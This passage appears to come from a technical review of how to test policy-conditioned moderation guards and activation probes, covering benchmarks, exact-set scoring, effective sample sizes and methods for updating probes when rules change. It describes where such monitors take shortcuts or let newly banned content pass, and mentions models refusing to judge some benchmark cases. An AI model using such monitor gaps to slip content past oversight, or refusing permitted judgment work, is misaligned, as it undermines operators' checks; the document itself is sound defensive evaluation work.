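Detecting whether a finished response satisfies an instruction seems harder. Sadhu and colleagues tested their probe on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check. The probe's AUROC was 0.628, compared with 0.574 for a bag of words. Choosing the candidate with the best probe score out of five raised the pass rate by 5.2 percentage points over a random choice. But the probe didn't beat simple counts of formal features in any of the seven requirement categories, so it may have responded to the form of the text without relating it to the instruction.

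A test of whether activations reflect an instruction should count only the cases where the instruction matters. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) studied robot-control models by changing the instruction while keeping each of 256 scenes the same, so any change in a scene's representation had to come from the words. The probe had to identify which parts of the image showed the object the instruction referred to. Most of the image was background, which was never the target, so a probe could have been right most of the time by always predicting "not the target". The paper therefore excluded the background from its analysis.

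Training can produce high scores on tasks with written rules, but a model can also score well by learning a pattern in the situations. In *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to choose actions under written policies. The model encodes each possible action separately so that it can reuse the result. Before fine-tuning, it chose correctly in both halves of a pair 30% of the time. Afterwards it did so 98.7% of the time, on rules that weren't in the training data.

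Each pair keeps the rule and changes one fact, such as whether a payment request arrived before or after the deadline. A model could pass by learning that late requests usually lead to a refusal. Rajput and colleagues acknowledge this and say they haven't yet run the decisive test, which would change only the rule. On 36 real decisions with short written rules, the trained model was right 50% of the time, the same as before training. A version that read the rule, the situation and each possible action together was right 86% of the time.

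## Benchmarks with changing policies and how their validation differs

Testing a guard that reads a policy at run time requires varying the policies as well as the texts. SafePyramid, which Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026, does this with 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, 3,000 policies and 61,699 different rules. The model has to list every rule that a conversation violates, whereas many tests of guards only require a verdict of safe or unsafe.

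### Three levels of policy

The conversations cover ten domains, including privacy, fraud and defamation, and average 12.8 turns. Each one comes with three policies of increasing difficulty:

| Level | What it tests | Rules per policy | Violated rules per policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | Rules that a model can judge one at a time | 16.1 | 5.5 |
| L1 | The same rules, plus exceptions and conditions | 28.7 | 6.3 |
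| L2 | The same kinds of rule in an invented framework | 33.0 | 6.8 |

In one privacy conversation, the founder of a start-up wants to store voice recordings from people's homes without asking for consent each time, and the chatbot suggests cloud services and a database layout. The L0 policy has 17 rules. Nine are "decisive", meaning the conversation contains enough evidence to tell whether it violates them, and it violates six. The other eight are distractors on related subjects. For example, one bans explaining how to re-identify people in anonymised recordings, which never comes up. The correct answer lists only the six violated rules.

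L1 adds about 13 exceptions and conditions per policy. An exception can replace a rule with a different requirement. In one example, a user's urgent deadline triggers an exception that waives a privacy rule but requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop compiling data until lawyers approve. The chatbot doesn't do this, so the conversation violates the exception's requirement instead of the original rule.

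In L2, Zhang and colleagues rewrite the policy using fictional concepts defined in the prompt, so a model can't rely on what it learned about privacy or fraud in training. This tests whether the model can learn a new framework from the policy itself. They don't claim that real policies look like this.

Language models wrote both the conversations and the policies. Three models that hadn't written a given policy then labelled its rules by majority vote. Human experts reviewed random samples and agreed with the models over 90% of the time. Some wrong labels probably remain in the unreviewed cases, and exact scoring is sensitive to them. If 1% of labels were wrong, independently of each other, 28% of the L2 answer keys would contain at least one error. The benchmark also has no human baseline, so nobody knows how often a trained moderator would find the complete set.

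### How often models find the exact set

Zhang and colleagues tested ten general-purpose models at their highest reasoning settings. They also tested GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a pair of policy-conditioned guards from OpenAI with 20 and 120 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model listed all the violated rules and no others.

| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 | Cases refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
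| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 | 5.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.4 | 29.6 | 12.5 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0 | 30.2 | 13.1 | 0.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7 | 19.3 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Opus 4.7 is slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 at identifying the exact set of violated rules at L0 and L2, but GPT-5.5 leads on the main measure, the rule matching rate, with an average of 54.2% over the three levels. This measure gives partial credit. For a conversation with six violated rules, a model gets half credit if it misses one rule, wrongly adds one, or does both, and no credit if it makes more errors than that.

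These scores leave out cases a model refused to judge. If refusals counted as failures and were equally common at each level, GPT-5.5's average would fall to about 50%, and the six best models would be within two points of each other. An operator must handle every refused case, so the adjusted figures are more realistic.

Part of the drop from L0 to L1 comes from the length of the policies. A model that judged each rule correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right 52% of the time with 16 rules, 31% with 29 and 26% with 33. GPT-5.5's L0 and L1 scores are close to the first two figures, but its L2 score is only half the third. Zhang and colleagues also measured how many individual rules each model got wrong. Those results imply that GPT-5.5 misjudged roughly 4% of rules at both L0 and L1, and 6% to 9% at L2. Grok 4.3's error rate rose from about 4% at L0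 to at least 6% at L1, so exceptions and conditions did make its judgments less accurate.

At L0, GPT-5.5 sometimes matched a keyword without checking who had made a claim or whether the chatbot had denied it. At L1, models often wrongly applied exceptions because one phrase resembled their conditions. A forum could see the same error with its dealer rule, since a post that begins "I'm not a licensed dealer, but" contains nearly all the words of the exception. At L2, GPT-5.5 sometimes reported a conditional rule as violated when it should have used that rule to decide about another rule.

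More computation helped mainly with the harder policies. GPT-5.5's matching rate was 5.5 points higher at L1 and 14.5 points higher at L2 with the highest reasoning setting than with the low one, but it hardly changed at L0. Zhang and colleagues also ran Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, a program that lets a model work through a task in many steps. On a subset of 900 cases, this raised its matching rate from 52.6% to 62.0% at L1 and from 35.4% to 42.6% at L2. A probe that reads activations from a single pass can't benefit from either kind of extra computation.

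### Scoring one rule at a time

The results above come from per-policy scoring, in which the model reads the whole policy and lists the violated rules. Some guards can only give a yes-or-no verdict, so Zhang and colleagues also used per-rule scoring. The guard judges one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already arranged for it, and the evaluator collects the positive verdicts into a set. The table compares exact-set percentages under the two methods.

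| Model | L0: whole policy / one rule at a time | L1 | L2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 / 47.8 | 35.3 / 51.5 | 12.9 / 12.1 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6 / 46.5 | 2.0 / 42.3 | 0.2 / 8.0 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 36.8 / 37.5 | 2.3 / 28.4 | 0.0 / 5.2 |
| FlexGuard, 8 billion parameters | – / 26.7 | – / 6.2 | – / 1.4 |
| DynaGuard, 8 billion parameters | – / 6.5 | – / 0.0 | – / 0.1 |

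The larger Safeguard model improved from 2% to 42% at L1. It can often apply an exception that is placed next to the rule it modifies, but it can't match exceptions to rules by itself in a policy of 29 rules. Moderators could presumably do this matching once, when they write the policy, because it doesn't depend on the post. Placing exceptions next to their rules didn't help much at L2, where the model also has to learn what the terms mean.

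Scoring each rule separately across all three levels takes about 78,000 judgments instead of 3,000. An operator would have to make proportionally more judgments on live traffic too.

DynaGuard's 6.5% at L0 is about what a guard would score if it judged each rule correctly 84% of the time and its errors were independent. That accuracy might be acceptable for a forum with one rule, but it is far too low for a forum that has 16 rules and wants a complete list of violations.

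### What counts as an unseen policy

Developers of policy-conditioned guards usually say that they tested them on new policies. How new these policies are varies a lot.

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained a 9-billion-parameter guard on seven topics, including hate speech, harassment and drug sales. They started from one moderate policy per topic and wrote four others, ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some topics they also made small changes to each version, such as removing one group from those a hate-speech policy protects. The same text therefore appears in the training data with different labels under different policies. Chakrabarti and colleagues call this contradictory example training, and intend it to stop the guard from learning a single notion of what is acceptable.

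To make sure the wording of a policy determined the label, they had a language model rephrase the policy and compared the labels an automated system gave under both versions. They revised the policy until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. This is a sensible check for any test of rule-following, because a detector can't be expected to consistently apply a rule whose meaning changes when it is paraphrased.

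The test used randomly held-out texts and policy variations. The guard's F1 was 73% on harassment and 91% on hate speech, where GPT-4o scored 87%. But every test policy covered a topic from the training data, and some may have differed from a training policy by a single definition. These results support using the guard when moderators adjust a policy on a familiar topic, but they provide little evidence of how well it would enforce a ban on an unfamiliar one.

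Chakrabarti and colleagues also tested the guard on Ethos, an external hate-speech dataset, where it matched GPT-4o's F1 of 84%. They take this as a sign that the guard generalises well to new policies. However, Llama Guard 3 reached 83% and ShieldGemma 82% with fixed taxonomies, so a guard can do well on Ethos without adapting to a new policy.

*SingGuard* has a more demanding test with 2,000 examples. Language models wrote a new rule for each example, and other models checked that the rule didn't duplicate the guard's default policy. Some of the new rules apply to the content and others don't, so the correct verdict can stay the same or change in either direction, giving four combinations of old and new verdict. If these were equally common, a guard that always applied its default policy perfectly would be right half the time. The SingGuard model was right 74.2% of the time in its slow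 reasoning mode, compared with 64.7% for the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B.

Two unrelated guards are called AdaGuard. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe one from the bank Capital One in *AdaGuard*. They set aside 20 categories of input before writing any policies, so no policy for those categories could reach the training data. This separates training and held-out data more strictly than holding out variations of a known policy. The table gives F1 on the held-out set, counting each text once even if it came with several policies.

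| Guard | F1 | Seconds per text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 88.8 | 3.9 |
| Capital One's AdaGuard, reasoning on every policy | 88.2 | 11.6 |
| The same guard, reasoning only on policies it judges hard | 88.2 | 7.5 |
| The same guard, no reasoning | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, low reasoning effort | 86.7 | 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, high reasoning effort | 77.7 | 63.0 |
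| DynaGuard-8B, no reasoning | 79.6 | 2.3 |
| WildGuard-7B, fixed taxonomy | 77.5 | 1.4 |

Gemma 4 did best without training as a guard. More reasoning made the Safeguard model worse, unlike GPT-5.5 on SafePyramid. WildGuard came within about two points of DynaGuard despite its fixed taxonomy. The held-out categories were new to Capital One's guard, but they came from public safety datasets and may well overlap with WildGuard's own categories. Part of this test could therefore measure how well guards recognise familiar kinds of harm.

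*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the other guard, which judges what AI agents do with tools under policies of 1 to 100 rules. In some of its training cases, the agent's actions stay the same while a permission, limit or exception in the policy changes. Related versions of a case all go in either the training set or the test set. The test set, AdaptiveSafety, has 1,000 cases, half of them violations.

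Feng and colleagues also ran several models on DynaBench, whose test set has 543 conversations. DynaBench comes from the same paper as DynaGuard, and many of its rules concern how a chatbot should respond, such as never using emojis.

| Model | Safe/unsafe accuracy on AdaptiveSafety | Safe/unsafe accuracy on DynaBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdaGuard-8B (Feng and colleagues) | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
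| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |
| Jev, a commercial model from September 2026 | 82.4% | 83.6% |

Both specialised guards did much better on the benchmark from their own developers. GPT-5.2 did better on DynaBench than on AdaptiveSafety, so DynaBench isn't simply harder. A guard can therefore do well on new policies from the process that produced its training data but score 13 to 16 points lower on policies that someone else wrote. Feng and colleagues say that their DynaBench results don't establish transfer to new kinds of policy without further training.

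### Benchmarks that word counts can solve

Sadhu and colleagues trained bag-of-words classifiers on seven compliance benchmarks to see which ones a detector could solve without comparing the text with the rule. They called a benchmark "degenerate" if the bag-of-words classifier did well on it and their own probe didn't clearly do better.

| Benchmark | Word counts, AUROC | Probe, AUROC | Their verdict |
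| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DynaBench | 0.982 | 0.784 | degenerate |
| AIReg-Bench | 0.957 | 0.943 | degenerate |
| SafePyramid | above 0.90 | 0.871 | degenerate |
| OmniCompliance | 0.896 | 0.952 | degenerate |
| CompliBench | 0.879 | 0.700 | borderline |
| FlexBench | 0.802 | 0.832 | usable |
| IFEval | 0.574 | 0.628 | usable |

The verdicts depend partly on how good the probe is, so a better one might show a clear advantage on some of the benchmarks that failed. The word-count scores are more informative, but they mean different things on different benchmarks.

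For DynaBench, Sadhu and colleagues gave the classifier only the conversations, without the policies, and trained and tested it on separate parts of the test set. When they trained it on DynaBench's published training data instead, it did about as well as chance on the test set. A guard trained on that data couldn't have learned this shortcut from word counts, so the classifier's 0.982 doesn't explain why DynaGuard gets 80% right. But the labels can be predicted from the conversations alone, so a high score on DynaBench isn't evidence that a guard used the policy.

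The SafePyramid result is the opposite, because the classifier used the rule but not the conversation. With only the conversation, AUROC was exactly 0.500. Sadhu and colleagues' table nevertheless describes every classifier in it as blind to the policy.

The distractors offer a possible explanation. They make up about half the rules at L0, and no conversation violates them. Given the average numbers of rules, a classifier that recognised distractors from their wording and gave every decisive rule the same higher score would reach an AUROC of about 0.90 without reading any conversations. A probe or guard trained on SafePyramid's labels could learn to do this, but general-purpose models like GPT-5.5 haven't had a chance to learn it from those labels.

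Sadhu and colleagues also selected pairs from SafePyramid that have the same conversation and rule wording but opposite labels because the rest of the policy differs. Word counts and the probe both scored 0.500 on these pairs. This is a strict test if the detector receives the whole policy, but if it receives only the conversation and the one rule, the two inputs are identical and any detector will score exactly 0.500.

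Labels from human experts don't prevent the problem. Experts labelled the 120 documents about AI systems in AIReg-Bench, but the compliant and non-compliant documents differ in style. In CompliBench, the data accompanying 823 of the 830 violating replies includes a modified instruction, so a detector that received this data could infer almost every label from it. Sadhu and colleagues think that such shortcuts arise when the author of a text already knows its label, because the label then influences the wording. IFEval, where a program checks each response, had by far the lowest word-count score.

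### An easy verdict and a hard set

A safe/unsafe label can be easy to guess even when the violated rules are hard to identify. The average L0 policy in SafePyramid has 5.5 violated rules, so a detector that called every conversation unsafe would probably be right almost every time, but it wouldn't identify which rules each conversation violated. The hypothetical classifier that recognises distractors would do better, but in the example about voice recordings it would list nine rules when the answer is six.

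Feng and colleagues' results allow a direct comparison on the same cases. On all 1,000 cases, AdaGuard-8B gave the right safe/unsafe verdict 89.5% of the time and the exact set 77.1% of the time. For GPT-5.2 the figures were 76.1% and 52.7%. Half the cases have no violation, and a model that passes one of these gets credit for the exact set too. Subtracting them shows what happened on the 500 cases that did violate a rule:

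| Model | Violating cases flagged | Exact set identified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdaGuard-8B | 82% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 65% | 43% |
| Jev | 88% | 39% |

GPT-5.2 flagged nearly all the violations but named exactly the right rules in only half the cases it flagged. If moderators tell users which rule they broke, or attach different penalties to different rules, the second column matters more.

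Identifying which rules a conversation violates can be almost as easy as deciding whether it violates any. On DynaBench, GPT-5.2's score fell only from 83.1% to 82.9% when it had to name the violated rules. Its recall was identical for whole conversations and for individual rules, which suggests that a violating conversation in DynaBench usually breaks just one listed rule.

### Two kinds of validation

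Most of the probe studies validate a classifier for one fixed topic. Even a leave-one-dataset-out test normally keeps the same question. Showing that a detector follows rules requires a different experiment:

| | Fixed-topic classification | Rule-following classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the tester samples | Texts, under one definition | Rules, then several texts for each rule |
| What the tester holds out | Texts, and ideally whole sources of text | Whole rules with all their paraphrases and variants, and ideally whole topics |
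| Controls | Word counts; harmless texts on the same subject | Text without the rule; rule without the text; the same text under a changed rule |
| Metric | AUROC, and TPR at 1% FPR | The same measures for each rule separately; complete crossed sets; exact sets of violated rules |
| Threshold | Set on labelled texts for that topic | Set before the test and used for every new rule, unless the operator will have labels for each one |
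| What a good result supports | The detector finds this category in similar texts | The detector applies new rules similar to those in the sample |

If testers choose the best threshold for each new rule, they use labels that moderators won't have when the rule changes. A detector could have a high AUROC under every rule but need a threshold of 0.3 for one and 0.8 for another.

The controls are needed even when all the test rules are new, because a guard can detect most violations and still give nearly all the same verdicts when the rule is reversed, as LPG did.

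Each benchmark above satisfies part of the right-hand column. *SingGuard* and AdaptiveSafety change the policy while keeping the content the same. Capital One's test holds out whole categories, and SafePyramid has by far the most rules. A particular forum would get more use from a smaller test that combines these features and uses rules its moderators have written or considered.

### Why the number of rules matters more than the number of texts

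Suppose a tester chooses 40 new rules, applies each to 50 texts, and finds that a detector is right in 85% of the 2,000 judgments. If the judgments were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 2,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

Results for posts under the same rule aren't independent. If the detector misreads "no sales except by licensed dealers", it will probably be wrong about many of the 50 posts under that rule. The tester has sampled only 40 rules, so some of the error in the average comes from which rules were chosen.

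Let k be the number of rules, m the number of texts per rule, and ρ the correlation between the correctness of two judgments under the same rule. The variance of the average is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent judgments. The test carries as much information as this many independent judgments:

n_eff = k·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

With ρ = 0.2, the denominator is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 2,000 judgments are equivalent to about 185 independent ones, and the margin of error becomes about 5 points. With 400 rules and 5 texts per rule, the total is still 2,000 judgments, but the denominator is 1.8. They are then equivalent to about 1,110 independent judgments, and the margin is about 2 points.

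| Rules | Texts per rule | Total judgments | Equivalent independent judgments | Margin at 85% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 1,111 | ±2.1 points |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 185 | ±5.1 points |
| 40 | 5,000 | 200,000 | 200 | ±4.9 points |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5 | too few rules for a meaningful margin |

Adding texts to the same 40 rules quickly stops helping, because n_eff cannot exceed k/ρ, which is 200 here. The last row is the usual fixed-topic test. Its 2,000 texts are enough to measure the detector's accuracy on one rule to within 1.6 points, but they provide almost no information about its accuracy on other rules.

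The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. At an average accuracy of 85%, it means the detector's accuracy on individual rules has a standard deviation of about 16 points, so the detector might be nearly perfect on one rule and right 65% of the time on another. A tester can estimate the correlation from a pilot study with a few dozen rules. If it were 0.05, the test with 40 rules of 50 texts each would have a margin of error of 2.9 points.

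Closely related rules shouldn't count as separate samples either. Chakrabarti and colleagues made 15 to 25 variations of a policy for some topics, and a guard that applies one hate-speech policy correctly will probably do the same with most of its variants. Sadhu and colleagues correctly calculate uncertainty over the 200 sets in their crossed benchmark instead of its 800 rows.

Capital One's test has 20 held-out categories. If results within a category had a correlation of 0.2, the test would provide no more information than 100 independent judgments, however many texts it contained. An accuracy of 88% would then have a margin of error of at least 6 points. F1 behaves somewhat differently from accuracy, and comparing guards on the same texts cancels some of the noise, but the differences of one or two points between the best guards are probably too small to rank them.

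## Ways to update a probe after a rule change

A probe doesn't take rules as input, so a fixed probe can't apply a new one. Its operator can instead put the new rule into the labels for retraining the probe, the logic that combines several detectors, a set of permitted examples, or a second model that reads the texts the probe passes on.

### Retraining on examples generated from the rule

The most direct method is to turn the written rule into training data:

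1. Write the rule in enough detail to settle the likely borderline cases.
2. Have a language model generate texts that violate the rule and similar texts that don't.
3. Label each text, either by what the generator intended or by the verdict of a separate judge.
4. Run the texts through the monitored model, save its activations and refit the probe.
5. Set a new threshold and test the probe on real texts that people have labelled.

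Anthropic trains its probes this way, on synthetic exchanges based on a constitution. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used about a quarter of the exchanges because adding more didn't improve the probe. They also found that yes-or-no labels from the generation process worked about as well as probabilities from a larger classifier trained for the same task. After a rule change, the yes-or-no labels are more convenient, because an operator would have to retrain the larger classifier before using it to label exchanges under the new rule.

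Generating the data can be cheap and quick. In *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025), Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 examples for each of twelve policy categories, for about $20 in total. At that price, the 70,000 prompts in Anthropic's bioweapons experiment would cost about $1,200. Rachmil and colleagues extracted the activations in 13 seconds per category, so most of the delay after a rule change would probably come from people checking the labels and testing the new probe.

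But a small generated dataset may not be enough. Rachmil and colleagues trained linear probes on their examples and tested them on DynaBench. F1 was 44.7 with a separate probe for each category and 63.8 with one probe for all of them. The paper's error rates by category imply that about 46% of the test conversations are violations, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 63, nearly the same as the single probe. The probes were trained on few examples, mostly single exchanges, while most of the test conversations were longer. We can't tell from F1 whether the probes ranked the conversations badly or just had the wrong threshold.

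Random errors in the generated labels harm the probe less than systematic ones. Suppose the forum adds the exception for licensed dealers and 5% of the generated labels are wrong at random. Most posts like C (the dealer's offer) still have the right label, so with enough examples the probe can learn the right verdict, although its scores will be poorly calibrated. If the generator instead overlooks the exception and labels every dealer's post as a violation, more data won't help. Testing on held-out generated posts won't reveal the problem either, because those posts are mislabeled in the same way.

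Rachmil and colleagues checked their labels with a GPT-5.1 judge, which agreed with the intended label on 98% of the generated data. People agreed with the judge on 95 of 100 examples. If the 98% also holds for those 100 examples, people would have disagreed with 3% to 7% of the intended labels.

A probe can learn the wrong distinction even when its training examples are labeled correctly. One of the rules lets a sales agent give discounts of up to 15% on request but forbids revealing the maximum. In the permitted example, the agent declines to state the maximum, and in the violating one, it offers 20%. A probe could learn from such pairs that any reply with a percentage is a violation, although the rule allows a 10% discount. The generator should also write permitted replies that contain percentages.

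A generated text can also differ from what was intended. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, address this in training data for guards that check AI agents' actions. They start from descriptions of actions meant to obey or break a policy, such as a transfer above a $500 limit. They kept 5,655 of the 6,603 descriptions after checking whether each could lead to a valid action of the intended kind. An agent then proposes an action, and they label the action it actually proposed. A program also checks the action against the rule, and they discard cases that it can't decide.

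After ten rounds of training on such data, the guard let a violation through in 8.2% of attacks, down from 19.6%. It wrongly blocked an action in 7.5% of harmless episodes, up from 3.6%. This guard reads the policy, so the result isn't evidence about probes, but the same checks would work for a probe's training data. The training and test data covered the same ten families of rules, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the guard handles a new kind of rule.

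### Logical rules over concept detectors

Retraining a probe requires new examples whenever a rule changes. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by detecting reusable concepts and writing each rule as a logical combination of them. They define 23 concepts, such as "threaten", "payment tools" and "build trust".

For each concept, GPT-4.1 wrote about 300 short texts. The researchers then told the monitored model to think about the concept while revising each text, and recorded the output of its attention layers as it wrote. They trained one small recurrent network on these recordings to do a job similar to a linear probe's. The network reads five tokens at a time and gives a separate probability for each concept, so it can detect several concepts at once.

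A concept counts as present in a conversation if its probability passes a threshold at any point. The phishing rule is then:

create content AND (tell someone to click OR tell someone to provide information OR personal information)

The table applies this rule to three things a chatbot might write, assuming that the detectors make no mistakes.

| What the chatbot writes | Create content | Click | Provide information | Personal information | Rule fires |
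| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An email from a fake bank: "Click here and confirm your card number" | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A reply explaining where to click for dark mode | no | yes | no | no | no |
| A shop's newsletter: "Click here to see our spring sale" | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

The newsletter isn't phishing, but the rule has no condition about deception. Adding one would require a detector for deception, which isn't among the 23 concepts.

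On Mistral-7B, the phishing rule caught 95% of phishing conversations and flagged almost none of 500 harmless ones on related subjects. A classifier trained on whole conversations from each misuse category flagged 35% of the harmless ones. This supports the idea that smaller concepts make a detector more precise. GPT-4, given only the conversations and a definition of phishing, did about as well as the rule.

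GPT-4.1 wrote both the phishing conversations and the harmless ones, and Rozenfeld and colleagues set the thresholds partly on misuse conversations from the same source. GAVEL did worse on outside data. It flagged 8.8% of ordinary conversations from one dataset and 0.8% from another. It caught 76% of outside phishing examples, using concepts and rules that an automated tool had written.

A forum with suitable detectors could write its rule as "offers something for sale AND firearm", then add "AND NOT licensed dealer" when the exception takes effect. The edit takes seconds and requires no retraining. But errors in the new detector can cause the forum to flag permitted posts or miss prohibited ones. If the detector recognises 90% of dealers' posts, the forum still flags the other 10%. If it also mistakes 5% of private sellers for dealers, the forum misses their offers. None of the nine rules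 that Rozenfeld and colleagues tested uses NOT. They also chose the concepts with these rules in mind and didn't test what happens when someone edits a rule later.

If two texts contain the same detected concepts, every possible rule gives them the same verdict. This limits what editing the logic can achieve in three ways:

- **Missing concepts.** To ban painkiller sales, the forum needs a detector for prescription drugs. GAVEL includes a tool that finds missing concepts and generates texts for them, but the operator then has to retrain the network that detects all the concepts.
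- **Numbers.** A detector for "keeps records" can't distinguish 30 days from 400. The operator could train one for "keeps records longer than 90 days", but would need another if the limit changed to 60.
- **Relations.** Someone might write "Selling my boat. Also, what are the laws on shotguns here?" The post contains an offer and a firearm, so the rule fires, although nobody is offering a firearm. Checking a shorter stretch of text at a time would help only when the two concepts are far apart.

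### Distance from permitted behaviour

Rachmil and colleagues mainly use their generated examples for a different kind of detector, which models what permitted replies look like and measures how far a new reply is from them.

Let μ be the average activation of the permitted examples and Σ their covariance. Σ can be written as UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular directions along which the permitted examples vary without correlation, and Λ contains the variance along each one. The method keeps the k directions with the largest variance (usually k = 15) and computes

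y = Λₖ^(−1/2) Uₖᵀ (h − μ)

score = ‖y‖

This transform is called whitening. Each number in y is the distance from the average along one direction, measured in standard deviations. Suppose permitted replies have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another. A reply that is 5 units from the average along both gets the values 0.5 and 5, so its score is about 5.02. Nearly all of the score comes from the second direction, where permitted replies vary less.

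The researchers split each category's 100 examples into sets of 80 and 20. They computed the transform from the permitted examples in the larger set, then chose the layer and threshold using the smaller set, which contained both permitted examples and violations. They call the method training-free because it involves no gradient-based optimisation, but it still needs labels. Preparation for twelve categories cost about $23, including the generated examples. Scoring a reply takes 0.03 to 0.05 seconds if the monitored model's activations are available.

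On DynaBench, whitening had an F1 between 66.8 with Mistral-7B and 86.0 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 73.1 for DynaGuard-8B and 70.1 for GPT-4o mini as a judge. With Qwen3-8B it reached 78.4, well above linear probes trained on the same model and examples. F1 was 67 with a single transform for all twelve rule categories, 75 with one per category, and 82 with one for each of four broader groups.

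With Qwen2.5-7B, the detector wrongly flagged 14% to 17% of permitted conversations in the five largest categories and 41% in the category for American health privacy law. These rates are far too high for a filter that acts alone. Rachmil and colleagues say they haven't systematically tested the detector at low false-positive rates.

The threshold also failed to transfer to a new kind of text. On 50 records of an airline agent using software tools, half of them violations, AUROC was 0.87 but F1 was 0.67, the same as flagging everything. Choosing a new threshold on 14 labelled records raised F1 to 0.86. The largest set used to choose a threshold had 50 records, as many as the whole test, so some records may have been used both to choose the threshold and to test it.

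None of this shows that the verdict depends on the rule, because DynaBench's labels can be predicted from the conversations alone. On the crossed benchmark, Sadhu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.498 for whitening, which is no better than chance.

The four-cell proof doesn't explain this result, because a distance isn't a linear score. Dropping directions might be part of the reason. In the deletion example, p is +1 for "delete" and −1 for "keep", and q is +1 for 400 days and −1 for 30 days. The permitted pairs, (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), vary along one diagonal, and the violations, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), lie on the other. Whitening both directions would put the violations very far from the permitted pairs, because the permitted pairs hardly vary along the violations' diagonal. But if the method keeps only the direction with the most variance, the violations score 0, lower than the permitted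 pairs.

Keeping every direction did worse in a comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, with an F1 of 67.2 against 82.2 for whitening with 15 directions. A covariance estimated from at most 80 examples has variance in at most 79 of the thousands of directions, and the smallest variances are mostly noise.

An exception for dealers causes a further problem, because adding their posts to the forum's permitted examples also makes private sellers' posts look closer to permitted ones. The added posts move the mean, μ, towards offers of guns and increase the variance in that direction.

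### An old probe with a reader that has the new policy

An operator can also leave the probe alone and have it pass suspicious texts to a model that reads the current policy. The rule change then takes effect as soon as someone edits the policy, but only for texts that the probe passes on:

share caught = share passed on × share of those that the reader catches

If the old probe sends 60% of newly banned texts to the reader and the reader catches 90% of those, the system catches 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of newly banned texts. A perfect reader would raise this only to 60%. Many of the policy-reading guards tested so far make frequent mistakes, so 90% may be optimistic.

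The operator can lower the probe's threshold, but this sends more texts to the reader. Suppose the probe's scores for permitted and newly banned texts are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with means of 0 and 1.85 respectively. Suppose also that the original threshold sends 5.5% of permitted texts to the reader, close to the share of traffic that Anthropic's probe escalates.

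| Newly banned texts passed on | Permitted texts passed on | Newly banned texts caught, with a 90% reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 5.5% | 54% |
| 80% | 16% | 72% |
| 90% | 28% | 81% |
| 99% | 68% | 89% |

To catch 81% instead of 54%, the reader has to process about five times as many permitted texts. If the probe scores newly banned texts no higher than permitted ones, as a gun probe might with texts about painkillers, sending 90% of the newly banned texts to the reader means sending it 90% of all texts.

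A broader first stage is less sensitive to changes in the rule. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues mention that OpenAI uses a first stage that only decides whether a text is about biology. A similar filter for firearms would send posts A, B and C to the reader under every version of the forum's rule, and the reader would apply the details of the rule. The filter would send more harmless posts to the reader than a probe for gun sales would, and it would still miss posts about painkillers.

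Exceptions are easier, because the old probe already sends the reader the posts that the new rule allows, and the reader can clear them. This works only if the reader makes the final decision. With Anthropic's weighted average, a dealer's post that gets +4 from the old probe and −4 from the reader would score 0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 4 = +0.4, so a threshold of 0 would still flag it. Anthropic's second stage is itself a classifier trained on a constitution, so a rule change would require retraining it or replacing it with a model that reads the policy.

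The operator needs to measure directly what share of newly banned posts the probe passes on, because checking the reader's verdicts doesn't cover posts it never received. Sampling the posts that the probe held back is inefficient. If 500 of 100,000 posts are newly banned and the probe passes on 300 of them, the other 200 are among about 94,000 posts, and a random 1% of those would contain about two. Collecting or writing 100 posts that break the new rule and counting how many the probe passes on takes less work. If the true rate is 60%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, provided that the posts resemble real ones.

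### Choosing a method and testing it again

Which method works depends on the change. The table assumes that the operator starts with a working detector for the old rule.

| Change | Retraining | Concept rules | Whitening | Old probe, then reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stricter rule | works with examples near the new boundary | works if a concept separates the newly banned texts | needs new permitted examples | works only for texts the probe passes on |
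| New category | works with examples of it | usually needs a new concept | needs a new transform | likely to miss much of it |
| Exception | needs closely matched examples | works if the exception has a detector | may make violations look permitted | works if the reader decides |
| New number or relation | works only if the activations contain the result | needs a new concept | chance on crossed rules | works if the reader can make the comparison |
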